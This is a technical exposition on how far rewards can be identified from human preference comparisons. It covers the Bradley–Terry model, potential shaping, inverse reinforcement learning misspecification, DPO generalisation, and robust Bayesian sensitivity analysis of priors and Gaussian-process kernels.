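We can treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns the data that people with that reward would produce. For comparisons, $f(R)$ is the full table of choice probabilities. Two rewards belong to the same class if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. Skalse and colleagues call the division of all rewards into these classes the invariance partition of $f$. A learner that fits the data perfectly may return any reward in the same class as the true one. The true reward is then partially identifiable, meaning that the data determine its class but not which member of the class it is.

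That may not matter. Let $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions). The ambiguity is harmless for this purpose if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards.

The setting is a Markov decision process, in which a machine moves between states by taking actions. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. A trajectory $\xi$ has the return $G(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer $\xi_2$ to $\xi_1$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\xi_2)-G(\xi_1))\big)$, where the known parameter $\beta$ sets the noise level.

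Suppose people compare all possible fragments of trajectories, including single transitions and the empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so the probability $P$ that people prefer a transition $x$ to the empty fragment determines its reward, $R(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined.

Complete trajectories leave more open. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

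$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, at the same discount. These terms cancel, leaving only the starting state's potential, so $G'(\xi) = G(\xi) - \Phi(s_0)$. If all starting states have the same potential $k$, every return falls by $k$ and no choice probability changes. This change to the reward is called $k$-initial potential shaping.

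| What people compare | What the data leave free |
|---|---|
| All possible fragments, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| All possible trajectories from starting states, with Bradley–Terry noise | $k$-initial potential shaping, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| All possible fragments, without noise | Rewards of impossible transitions and positive scaling; in some environments, any increasing change that keeps zero at zero |
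| All possible trajectories from starting states, without noise | At least $k$-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Lotteries over trajectories from starting states, without noise | Exactly $k$-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and rewards of unreachable transitions |

Noise in human choices helps identify the reward, because a noisy chooser makes more mistakes when two returns are close. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals the size of the gap, while a perfect chooser reveals only which return is larger. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

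With language models, the prompt is the starting state, and its potential is the separate constant per prompt that comparisons leave free.

### When people compare only some trajectories

The theorems require comparisons of all possible trajectories, and Skalse and colleagues leave restricted sets of trajectories for future work. With Bradley–Terry noise, the earlier definition of an unqueried direction gives the basic answer. Let $n_\xi(x)$ be the number of times trajectory $\xi$ passes through transition $x$, with later visits discounted. Then $G(\xi) = \sum_x n_\xi(x) R(x)$, which is a linear reward with visit counts as features. A change $v$ to the reward is therefore unqueried exactly when

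$$\sum_x v(x)\,\big[n_\xi(x) - n_{\xi'}(x)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every compared pair } (\xi, \xi').$$

If a transition appears in no compared trajectory, the comparisons leave its reward completely undetermined, even if the machine can easily reach it. The same is true if the transition has equal counts on both sides of every pair. When transitions always occur together, their rewards are only partly undetermined. If a robot opens a drawer and always takes out a knife one step later, the data can constrain only $R(\text{open}) + \gamma R(\text{take})$, and the prior determines how that sum is split between the two rewards.

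Preference datasets for language models cover a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens, while even the largest datasets contain millions of pairs.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Potential shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it doesn't change which action is best. Rewards on transitions that no policy can reach don't affect the best policy either. Noisy comparisons of all trajectories therefore suffice to find an optimal policy in the same environment.

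Something similar holds for chatbots. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe the usual training objective as high reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If the penalty has weight $\kappa$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\kappa\big).$$

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1.

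Comparisons without noise can fail to determine the reward even when they cover every outcome. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 10 under one hypothesis and 0, 9 and 10 under another. The order is the same under both, so comparisons between the outcomes can't distinguish them. But an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 5, which beats the middle outcome only under the first hypothesis.

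The ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the reachable states differ greatly between training and deployment, no guarantee is possible and the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. For learning from demonstrations (watching what an expert does), they prove that a much smaller change is enough. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the true reward is zero in both. A reward of +100 for one and −100 for the other also averages zero, so it predicts the same expert behaviour. But if the probabilities in deployment are 60% and 40%, the action appears to be worth +20, or −20 with the signs swapped. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, rewards like these can give an action any expected reward and still fit the demonstrations perfectly.

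Comparisons of whole trajectories avoid this problem, because people see which state the action led to. More generally, if each of two data sources rules out some rewards that the other doesn't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. But Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest collecting data in several environments.

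### Without an assumed model of choice

All of this takes the model of choice as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals without such a model. They work in inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer a reward from someone's actions, and they assume the learner has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy $\pi$. The person has a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The learner has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$.

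Their starting theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For any reward $R$ and behaviour $\pi$, take the planner $p$ that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. Then $p(R) = \pi$, so the behaviour rules out no reward. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the learner can already predict every action. They use a result by Everitt and colleagues to add that, whatever policy the learner then adopts, its regret (the shortfall from the best policy) is at least half the largest possible under some reward.

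The usual remedy for such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward, and they construct three absurd splits:

- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
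- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Given $\pi$, each absurd split into a planner and a reward takes only a few more instructions to write down. No split can be much simpler than $\pi$, because running its planner on its reward produces $\pi$. The absurd splits are therefore among the simplest.

A simplicity prior can't reliably distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner $p$ turns the reward $R$ into the person's policy $\pi$, then the planner $-p$, defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, turns $-R$ into the same policy, since $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. A person who competently pursues $R$ therefore behaves like one who incompetently pursues $-R$. If the programs for the pairs $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ differ in length by at most $c$ bits, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, the odds between the two pairs stay within a factor of $2^c$ of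 even, whatever the person does.

The last premise is the conjecture that the split people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable split must include the exact size of each human bias. For example, it would have to account for why anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for telling preferences from mistakes. The argument against simplicity doesn't need this conjecture, because a simplicity prior would still fail to single out the reasonable split if it were just as simple as the absurd ones.

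A better objection is that program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true split has a one-character program and every other split has a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation are short. But choosing a language amounts to choosing a prior, so their result shows only that a general preference for simplicity isn't enough to identify the true split. A more specific prior might be enough. It would need what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's motives, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

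### How much of this applies to comparisons

In reward modelling, the Bradley–Terry model serves as the planner. Once a developer adopts it, the absurd splits no longer fit the comparisons. A reward of zero everywhere predicts that people choose each answer half the time, and the negated reward predicts that they usually choose the answer they actually reject. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore doesn't apply to a reward model with a fixed choice rule.

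But this is due to the assumption, not to comparisons being better data. If the choice rule is unknown, the same proof works, because for any reward there is a rule that ignores it and returns the observed choice probabilities. The inattentive annotators described earlier, who fall back on defaults, are a more realistic case. The Bradley–Terry model is a normative assumption too. Its core idea that people tend to choose what they consider better seems mild, but its exact logistic form is a stronger claim, so it matters what happens if that form is slightly wrong.

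*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows which errors in a model of human behavior are tolerable when a reward is learned from demonstrations. Among the models it covers, the Boltzmann-rational model is closest to Bradley–Terry. It assumes that people choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with long-run value. If the developer wants only the right optimal policies, this model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the developer wants the right ranking of all policies, the model can be wrong only about the noise level. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

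In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between rewards and find that very mild misspecification of the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains why. For a tiny $\epsilon$, the rewards $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ rank all policies in opposite orders. Yet both are close to zero, so under a model such as Boltzmann rationality they produce almost the same behaviour, and a slight error in the model is enough to mistake one for the other. Requiring all rewards to have the same size doesn't help, because one can add the same large potential-shaping term to both.

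Comparisons have a similar problem. Reward gaps of +0.02 and −0.02 predict choice probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, so a slight tendency to pick whichever answer comes first could reverse the gap's sign. This hardly matters among the compared answers, since people are nearly indifferent between them. But if the reward is linear and a new answer lies 100 times as far along the same direction, the gap there is 2 or −2, depending on that sign.

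### When a prior restores the guarantee

When the data can't identify the reward, an inductive bias guarantees the right decision for every possible true reward only if rewards that produce the same data call for the same decision. In the longer article, Skalse and Abate model such a bias as a rule that picks one reward from each class of rewards that produce the same data. If two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ in a class call for different decisions, the learner returns the same reward whichever is true, so it makes the wrong decision in at least one case. If errors come in degrees, a bias can help by picking the middle of a class, but it can't reduce the worst-case error to less than half the distance between the two most distant members.

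Assumptions about the true reward don't help much either if the learner doesn't use them. In most of Skalse and Abate's negative results, each reward is in the same class as a very different reward, which the learner may return instead.

The two together can work. Let $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ be a set of likely rewards that satisfies three conditions:

1. The true reward lies in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
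2. The learner returns a member of $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ whenever some member fits the data.
3. Members of $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ that fit the same data all lead to the same decision.

The decision is then right with probability at least $1-\delta$. Skalse and Abate suggest that $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ could be the set of sparse rewards or of rewards with low complexity. It could also be the set of rewards that depend only on the state and the action. This set excludes the reward that gives +100 and −100 for two outcomes of the same action, so a small change in the transition probabilities no longer does the same damage. In the two-feature example, limiting the weight on politeness to less than 0.4 would guarantee that answer A wins, if people's true weights are below 0.4.

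### Without a prior, nothing generalises

A good reward model needs a prior that relates the rewards of different behaviours. In a Gaussian process, assuming no such relation means setting the kernel to zero between any two distinct behaviours, so every new behaviour gets the prior mean.

The same is true without Gaussian processes. Take $m$ answers that nobody has compared, each of which could be better or worse than some reference answer. All $2^m$ patterns fit the data, and any method of prediction gets exactly half of the answers right when averaged over them. A method can beat a coin toss only if some patterns are more likely than others, and that assumption is a prior. A reward model that didn't depend on a prior would therefore do no better than chance outside the queried region.

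Song and colleagues simulated direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They gave 500 responses independent random rewards, treated each response as unrelated to the others, and generated 10,000 comparisons among half of them. During training, the average probability of the other half rose, although no comparison contained any information about them. This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities in a pair, each measured relative to the reference model. Halving both leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability has to go to other responses.

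In another simulation, the reward was linear in 16 features, and the comparisons covered 50 of 100 responses but not the best one. This time DPO made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely. Reinforcement learning with a separate linear reward model did the same. Song and colleagues made the true reward linear, so the experiment shows that a correct assumption helps, but it doesn't test whether the assumption holds for human preferences.

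They also give an example small enough to work by hand. Three responses have the features

$$\phi(y_1) = (1, 0), \qquad \phi(y_2) = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12), \qquad \phi(y_3) = (0, 1),$$

the reward is $r(y) = w^\top\phi(y)$, and people compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The printed weights are 10 and 1, which would make $y_3$ the worst response. The paper's conclusion that training should favour $y_3$ needs them the other way round, so let $w = (1, 10)$. The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10.

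With enough comparisons, the learner finds that $y_2$ beats $y_1$ by 4.5. The step from $y_2$ to $y_3$ changes the features by exactly as much as the step from $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$\phi(y_3) - \phi(y_2) = \phi(y_2) - \phi(y_1) = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac12).$$

Under any linear reward, $y_3$ must therefore also score 4.5 higher than $y_2$, so the learner ranks $y_3$ first even though no comparison includes it. Without linearity, rewards of 1, 5.5 and 3 would fit the data equally well.

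### Helpful and arbitrary priors

If we add a fourth response with features $(1,1)$, its reward exceeds the third's by $w_1$. The comparisons imply only that $w_2 - w_1 = 9$, so $w_1$ could be positive or negative. A Gaussian prior centred on zero, with equal and independent variances, has its posterior peak at $w = (-4.5, 4.5)$, which puts the fourth response 4.5 below the third. The true weights put it 1 above, so the learned ranking of these two responses is wrong even though the reward is linear and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

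Assuming the reward is linear is enough to rank $y_3$, because all linear rewards that fit the data rank it the same way. They differ in where they rank the fourth response, and the learner ranks it only because the prior is centred on zero. Developers often centre priors on zero for convenience, and nothing about people's preferences supports doing so here.

So a prior is helpful for a decision if there is good reason to think the true reward satisfies the prior's assumptions, and all the rewards that satisfy them and fit the data lead to the same decision. It is arbitrary if those rewards lead to different decisions and nobody has evidence for choosing between them. The same prior can be helpful for one decision and arbitrary for another, as it is for the third and fourth responses.

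The narrower the set of allowed rewards, the more often its members agree, but the less likely it is to contain the true reward. Linear rewards in two features form a very narrow set, and in the mini-golf study that set excluded the reward of anyone who preferred a moderate shot down the middle.

Some assumptions are also easier to check than others. If the reward is linear, people who compare $y_2$ with $y_3$ should choose $y_3$ about 99% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the assumption is wrong. Comparisons among the first three responses can't test whether the weights should be centred on zero, because adding the same number to both weights doesn't change the reward gaps between those responses. Only a comparison that includes the fourth response, or one like it, could show whether the centring was reasonable.

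Nobody writes down the set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ for a neural reward model, so a developer can't say how likely the set is to contain the true reward. But the developer can train several models on the same comparisons, with different base models or random seeds, and check whether they agree. If two models rank a pair of new answers in opposite orders, at least one is wrong. Models that agree may still share a mistake, especially if their base models were trained on mostly the same text.

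## Sensitivity analysis of a fitted model

Training several reward models to compare them takes a lot of compute. With a Bayesian reward model, a developer can often fit once and then calculate what the learned reward would have been under other priors. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis, which *An overview of robust Bayesian analysis* (Berger, Moreno and colleagues, 1994) describes as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

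### Ranges and rates of change

A global analysis finds the lowest and highest answers across a class of priors. A local analysis measures how fast the answer changes as the prior moves away from one starting prior.

Global and local sensitivity are both easy to calculate in the two-feature example, where the comparisons fix the weight on accuracy at 2 and never vary politeness. Answer A scores 2, and answer B has an expected score of $1.6 + 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the prior correlation between the two weights. Globally, B's expected score ranges from 0.6 to 2.6 if the class of priors contains every correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. Locally, it rises by 2 per unit of $\rho$. This rate gives the whole range here because the score is linear in $\rho$. In most models the score isn't linear, so the rate is only reliable near the starting prior.

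Local analysis is popular because it is cheap. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, restate an old result that turns the rate of change into a covariance. If $\psi$ is a parameter of the prior and $g(\theta)$ is the quantity of interest, then

$$\frac{d}{d\psi}\, E[g(\theta) \mid D] = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g(\theta),\; \frac{\partial \log p(\theta \mid \psi)}{\partial \psi} \;\Big|\; D\right).$$

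Anyone with posterior samples can estimate the right-hand side without refitting the model. In the two-feature example at $\rho = 0$, the derivative of the log prior with respect to $\rho$ is $w_1 w_2$. Since $w_1$ is known to be 2, the covariance is $\mathrm{Cov}(w_2, 2w_2) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_2) = 2$, which matches the direct calculation.

Giordano and colleagues tried this on 61,895 clicks on online advertisements, using a logistic model of which clicks led to a purchase or another desired action. Their straight-line forecast was that raising the precision of the prior on average advertiser quality by one unit would move two of the estimates by 0.39 and 0.35 posterior standard deviations, which they found perhaps surprising for such a large dataset. One of the two estimates was the weight on a feature that took fewer distinct values than the others, so its effect may have been hard to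 separate from the average. They then refitted the model at a range of values, and the forecast remained reasonably accurate even for shifts of more than two standard deviations.

Global analysis has the harder problem of choosing a class of priors. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, lists four requirements that Berger set out. The class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, big enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and extensible to higher dimensions. These requirements conflict. A class defined by a few parameters is easy to handle but may be too narrow. The class of all possible priors is the widest, but Pericchi notes that its posterior probabilities usually range from 0 to 1, which is uninformative.

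Even a class that looks modest can have this problem. An $\varepsilon$-contamination class keeps most of the original prior $\pi_0$ and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ with some other distribution $q$:

$$\Gamma = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, q\}.$$

In the two-feature example with $\rho = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $q$ can be any distribution. A $q$ that puts the accuracy weight at exactly 2 predicts the comparisons much better than the original prior does, so Bayes' rule shifts probability towards it. If the comparisons have narrowed the accuracy weight to a standard deviation of 0.1, the contamination grows from 10% of the prior to 89% of the posterior. This $q$ can also have any distribution over the politeness weight, so the probability that B beats A ranges from 4% to 93%. With 100 times as many comparisons, it ranges from 0.4% to 99%, so the extra data makes the answer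 less robust.

Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, prove that many local measures of sensitivity grow in proportion to $n^{k/2}$, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations, unless the class of priors is suitably restricted. This happens even if every prior in the class is quite close to the original. For a normal model with one parameter, one such restriction is to allow only normal priors with the same variance as the original, and the sensitivity then shrinks as data accumulate. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, suggest that robustness and learning conflict to some degree. In one of their examples, a tight constraint on how probable the data can be makes the answer robust but prevents learning, and loosening it allows learning but makes the answer brittle.

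In the two-feature example, we can fix this by requiring every $q$ to agree with the original prior about accuracy. The contamination then stays at 10%, and the probability that B is better stays between 31% and 41% however many comparisons people make. The same data and the same $\varepsilon$ can therefore give a range that covers nearly everything from 0% to 100% or one that is only ten points wide, depending on which priors are in the class.

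### Sensitivity and robustness

Giordano and colleagues therefore distinguish sensitivity from robustness, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Sensitivity is a measured quantity, such as the 2 points of score per unit of $\rho$. Robustness is a judgement that no reasonable prior would change the answer enough to matter, so it requires deciding which priors are reasonable and how large a change matters.

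Two rankings can be equally sensitive to $\rho$ but differ in robustness. Suppose a third answer, C, is as polite as B but has an accuracy of only 0.4. Its expected score is $0.8 + 2\rho$, so it has the same sensitivity to $\rho$ as B. But B overtakes A at a correlation of 0.2, while C does so only at 0.6. A developer who considers any correlation between 0 and 0.4 reasonable should distrust the ranking of A and B, but uncertainty about $\rho$ gives no reason to doubt the ranking of A and C.

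Choosing how to scale changes in the prior parameters takes judgement, because the right scaling differs from problem to problem. Giordano and colleagues decline to fix a standard amount of change, such as one unit in every parameter, because one unit of a correlation-like parameter isn't comparable to one unit of a mean.

### Searching for a kernel that changes the decision

Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice*, build a procedure around this judgement. Their starting point is that people usually have only vague beliefs about a function, for instance that it is smooth, and pick a convenient kernel that fits them. Many other kernels would fit equally well. The procedure looks for one that leads to a different decision:

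1. Choose a kernel $k_0$ in the usual way, and tune its parameters to maximise the evidence.
2. Choose a quantity $F$ calculated from the posterior, and a threshold $L$ at which the decision would change.
3. Define a set of kernels within $\varepsilon$ of $k_0$, and find the kernel in the set that pushes $F$ furthest towards $L$. Increase $\varepsilon$ until $F$ reaches $L$.
4. Ask whether the kernel that changed the decision expresses the same beliefs as $k_0$. If it does, the decision is non-robust.

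The third step needs a set that a computer can search. For stationary kernels, which depend only on the distance between two inputs, Stephenson and colleagues use the fact that such a kernel is a mixture of waves. The spectral density $S(\omega)$ gives the amount of each frequency $\omega$ in the mixture. They allow the density at each of 100 frequencies to rise or fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$, then climb the gradient of $F$, clipping any frequency that leaves its permitted band. For non-stationary kernels they warp the inputs. A small neural network $h$ moves each input slightly before the original kernel compares them, so that

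$$k_1(x,x') = k_0\big(x + h(x),\; x' + h(x')\big),$$

and a penalty discourages large movements.

For the fourth step they offer two tests. In the visual test, the user draws random functions from both priors and looks at them side by side. The draws use the same random numbers, so any difference comes from the kernels and not from luck. (A computer makes a draw by multiplying a list of independent Gaussian numbers by a matrix square root of the kernel matrix. Here it reuses the list and changes only the matrix.)

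The numerical test measures the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two priors at the training inputs. For Gaussian distributions with mean zero and covariance matrices $K_0$ and $K_1$, this is

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\Big(K_0 + K_1 - 2\big(K_0^{1/2} K_1 K_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)}.$$

A distance of 0.1 between two kernels means that their prior standard deviations differ by at most 0.1 at any input. To judge whether a distance is large, Stephenson and colleagues resample the training data many times, retune the original kernel on each resample, and record its distance from the original. A user who would have accepted most of those retuned kernels has little reason to reject another kernel at the same distance.

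### Four studies of kernel choice

Stephenson and colleagues start with 24 synthetic points scattered around a rising line. They ask what change to the kernel would raise the predicted value by 0.01 at a point in the middle of the data ($x = 2.0$) and at a point beyond its edge ($x = 6.25$). An appendix gives these locations as 3.05 and 5.29 instead. Beyond the edge, a kernel whose prior draws look identical to the original's is enough. In the middle, the change requires a kernel whose draws have much smaller peaks and troughs, and that kernel also fails the distance test. The 0.01 threshold is tiny, so what matters is the contrast between the two locations. We'd expect the same contrast between rewards inside and outside the queried region.

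In the second study, a model forecasts a hospital patient's heart rate 1.5 hours ahead, and an alarm goes off if the 95th percentile of the forecast exceeds 130 beats per minute. For one patient, whose heart rate was climbing when the data ended, the percentile stays below 130 under the original kernel. Letting each frequency change by 24% ($\varepsilon = 0.24$) is enough to set off the alarm, and the new kernel passes both tests. For another patient, whose rate was below 80 and falling, the only kernels that set off the alarm had visibly wilder prior draws, so the search did not show that the forecast was non-robust.

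The third study revisits a textbook forecast of carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, fitted to data up to 2003. The actual level passed 415 parts per million in 2019, more than three standard deviations above the forecast. Stephenson and colleagues searched for a warped kernel that would have predicted 415. Warping the whole kernel sometimes put the seasonal peak at the wrong time of year, which contradicts common knowledge about carbon dioxide, so they left the seasonal part unchanged. The kernel they then found predicts 415 and passes both tests. They got a similar result when an automatic procedure chose the original kernel, so a sophisticated method of choosing a kernel doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

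In the last study, the kernel comes from an infinitely wide 20-layer network that classifies handwritten digits from 1,000 training images. For each of 1,000 test images, Stephenson and colleagues looked for a warp that would lower the predicted digit by one (or turn a 0 into a 1), and they found one every time. At the training images, the warped kernels were much closer to the original than kernels with slightly different settings were, all of which classify well.

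This study is the most similar to a reward model, because the inputs have 784 dimensions and nobody has beliefs about the kernel. But I would rely on it least, because it uses a separate kernel for each test image. The distance test uses only the training images, so a warp can move one test image a long way and barely change the measured distance. The result shows that good performance on the data leaves predictions elsewhere loosely constrained, but not that a single plausible kernel would change many labels at once.

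Some of the conclusions also depend on the choice of distance. When Stephenson and colleagues replaced the 2-Wasserstein distance with the spectral norm or the infinity norm, which react to large absolute changes in the kernel matrix, the kernels that flipped the result in the synthetic extrapolation and the heart-rate alarm no longer counted as interchangeable with the originals. The conclusions for carbon dioxide and digits were the same with every distance they tried.

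### Why a failed search is not a certificate

The procedure can show that a result isn't robust, but it can't certify that one is, because the optimiser may miss a kernel that would change the result, and the class it searches may exclude such kernels. Stephenson and colleagues compare the procedure to a hypothesis test, which can reject a hypothesis but never accept it.

The earlier example with behaviours on a line shows how badly the second problem can bite. The only observation is $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, and the question is whether behaviour 3 is better than behaviour 1. The prediction has the same sign as its numerator, $k(2) + k(1) - k(3) - k(0)$, where $k(\tau)$ is the kernel at distance $\tau$. Writing the kernel as a mixture of waves, $k(\tau) = \int S(\omega) \cos(\omega\tau)\, d\omega$, turns the numerator into

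$$\int S(\omega)\; 2\,(2\cos\omega - 1)\sin^2\!\omega \;\, d\omega.$$

This is positive for waves longer than 6 units and negative for nearly all the shorter waves in these kernels. The most effective change within $\varepsilon$ therefore scales the long waves up and the short ones down, or the reverse.

With a lengthscale of 1, the model originally predicts that behaviour 3 is worse, and this prediction flips at $\varepsilon = 0.45$. Draws from the prior that flips it are about 9% larger than draws from the original prior, and as smooth as draws with a lengthscale of 1.26. A single comparison gives no basis for treating the two priors as different beliefs, so the ranking is non-robust.

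With a lengthscale of 3, the model originally predicts that behaviour 3 is better, and this prediction doesn't flip until $\varepsilon = 0.99$. By then the kernel has lost nearly all its long waves and represents quite different beliefs, so the search doesn't flag the prediction as non-robust. Yet the kernel with lengthscale 1 gives the opposite ranking, with equal evidence once each kernel has its best scale. The search can't reach that kernel because it can multiply the short waves by at most 2, and the kernel with lengthscale 3 contains almost none. Someone who ran the search only from a lengthscale of 3 would be wrongly reassured that the ranking is robust.

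Stephenson and colleagues also keep the noise model fixed. Allowing it to vary could only make the analysis more sensitive, so a finding of non-robustness would still hold. *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024) points out that changes to the likelihood have been studied much less than changes to the prior in this literature, and proposes a local measure for them. For reward models, the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people choose.

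### Making the prior stronger or weaker

A simpler check changes only the strength of the prior. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior to a power $\alpha$ close to 1, so that the posterior becomes

$$p_\alpha(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)^\alpha\, p(D \mid \theta).$$

Raising the prior to a power $\alpha$ strengthens it when $\alpha$ is above 1 and weakens it when $\alpha$ is below 1. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean does not change and the standard deviation becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The user can reweight the existing posterior samples by $p(\theta)^{\alpha-1}$ instead of refitting the model, and a statistical check on the weights shows when the approximation has become unreliable.

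The likelihood can also be raised to a power, and increasing that power is roughly like having more observations. If the posterior for a parameter responds to changes in the likelihood and hardly at all to changes in the prior, the data mostly determine it. If it responds to both, the prior and the data probably conflict. If it responds to the prior and barely to the likelihood, the data contain little information about that parameter.

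Kallioinen and colleagues measure the response as the distance between the cumulative distributions of the original and reweighted posteriors, per doubling of $\alpha$. They treat a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, 0.05 corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations, or a change of about 30% in the standard deviation. They advise users to adapt the cut-off to what counts as a meaningful change in their own problem.

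In one case study, a regression predicts body fat from 13 measurements, with the same seemingly harmless prior on each weight. The weight on wrist size has a sensitivity score of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood, which suggests that the two conflict. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so a plausible weight on wrist size is larger, and the shared prior was pulling it towards zero. With priors scaled to each measurement, the estimate moves from −1.45 to −1.86 and the apparent conflict disappears.

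A case closer to reward modelling is a logistic regression that distinguishes 100 genuine banknotes from 100 counterfeits, using measurements that separate the two groups perfectly. Only the prior keeps the weights finite, as in a reward model that can fit every label in its comparisons. All six weights are sensitive to the prior, and most respond little to changes in the likelihood.

Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors until the check stops giving warnings. They also say that a clean result means only that the posterior didn't respond to the one kind of change tested. In a model of a treatment for ear infections in children, they deliberately used an unreasonable prior for how much the children vary. The check flagged the variation parameter but not the treatment effects, even though those effects differed from the estimates under reasonable priors.

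### Strength and shape

The two-feature example shows what this kind of check can miss. Raising its Gaussian prior to the power $\alpha$ divides every variance and covariance by $\alpha$, so the correlation $\rho$ stays exactly as it was. The posterior for the weight on politeness then has

$$E[w_2 \mid D] = 2\rho, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w_2 \mid D) = \frac{1-\rho^2}{\alpha}.$$

With finite data the mean moves very slightly, because the prior has a little influence on $w_1$ too. The spread changes a lot. Halving $\alpha$ raises the standard deviation by 41%, and doubling it lowers the standard deviation by 29%. This is roughly at the cut-off, so the diagnostic may well flag $w_2$, and since the likelihood has no effect on the spread, the diagnosis of uninformative data would be correct. But a developer who wants to know which answer ranks higher would see this:

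| Prior correlation $\rho$ | Probability that B is better, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 76% | 84% |
| 0 | 39% | 34% | 29% |
| −0.5 | 13% | 5% | 1% |

The probability never crosses 50% along any row, whatever the value of $\alpha$, but it does down every column. A developer who began with $\rho = 0.5$ and tried every strength of prior would conclude that B reliably beats A.

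Changing one parameter's prior at a time can miss this as well. Roos, Martins and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models*, divide the change in one parameter's posterior by the change in its prior. A ratio of 1 means that the data did not reduce the difference between the two priors. This works well for the mean of the prior on politeness. With $\rho = 0$, shifting that mean shifts the posterior by the same amount, so the ratio is exactly 1. But the prior on $w_2$ alone is a standard normal distribution for every value of $\rho$. Changing $\rho$ therefore leaves the denominator at zero, and a search over priors for $w_2$ alone would never vary $\rho$.

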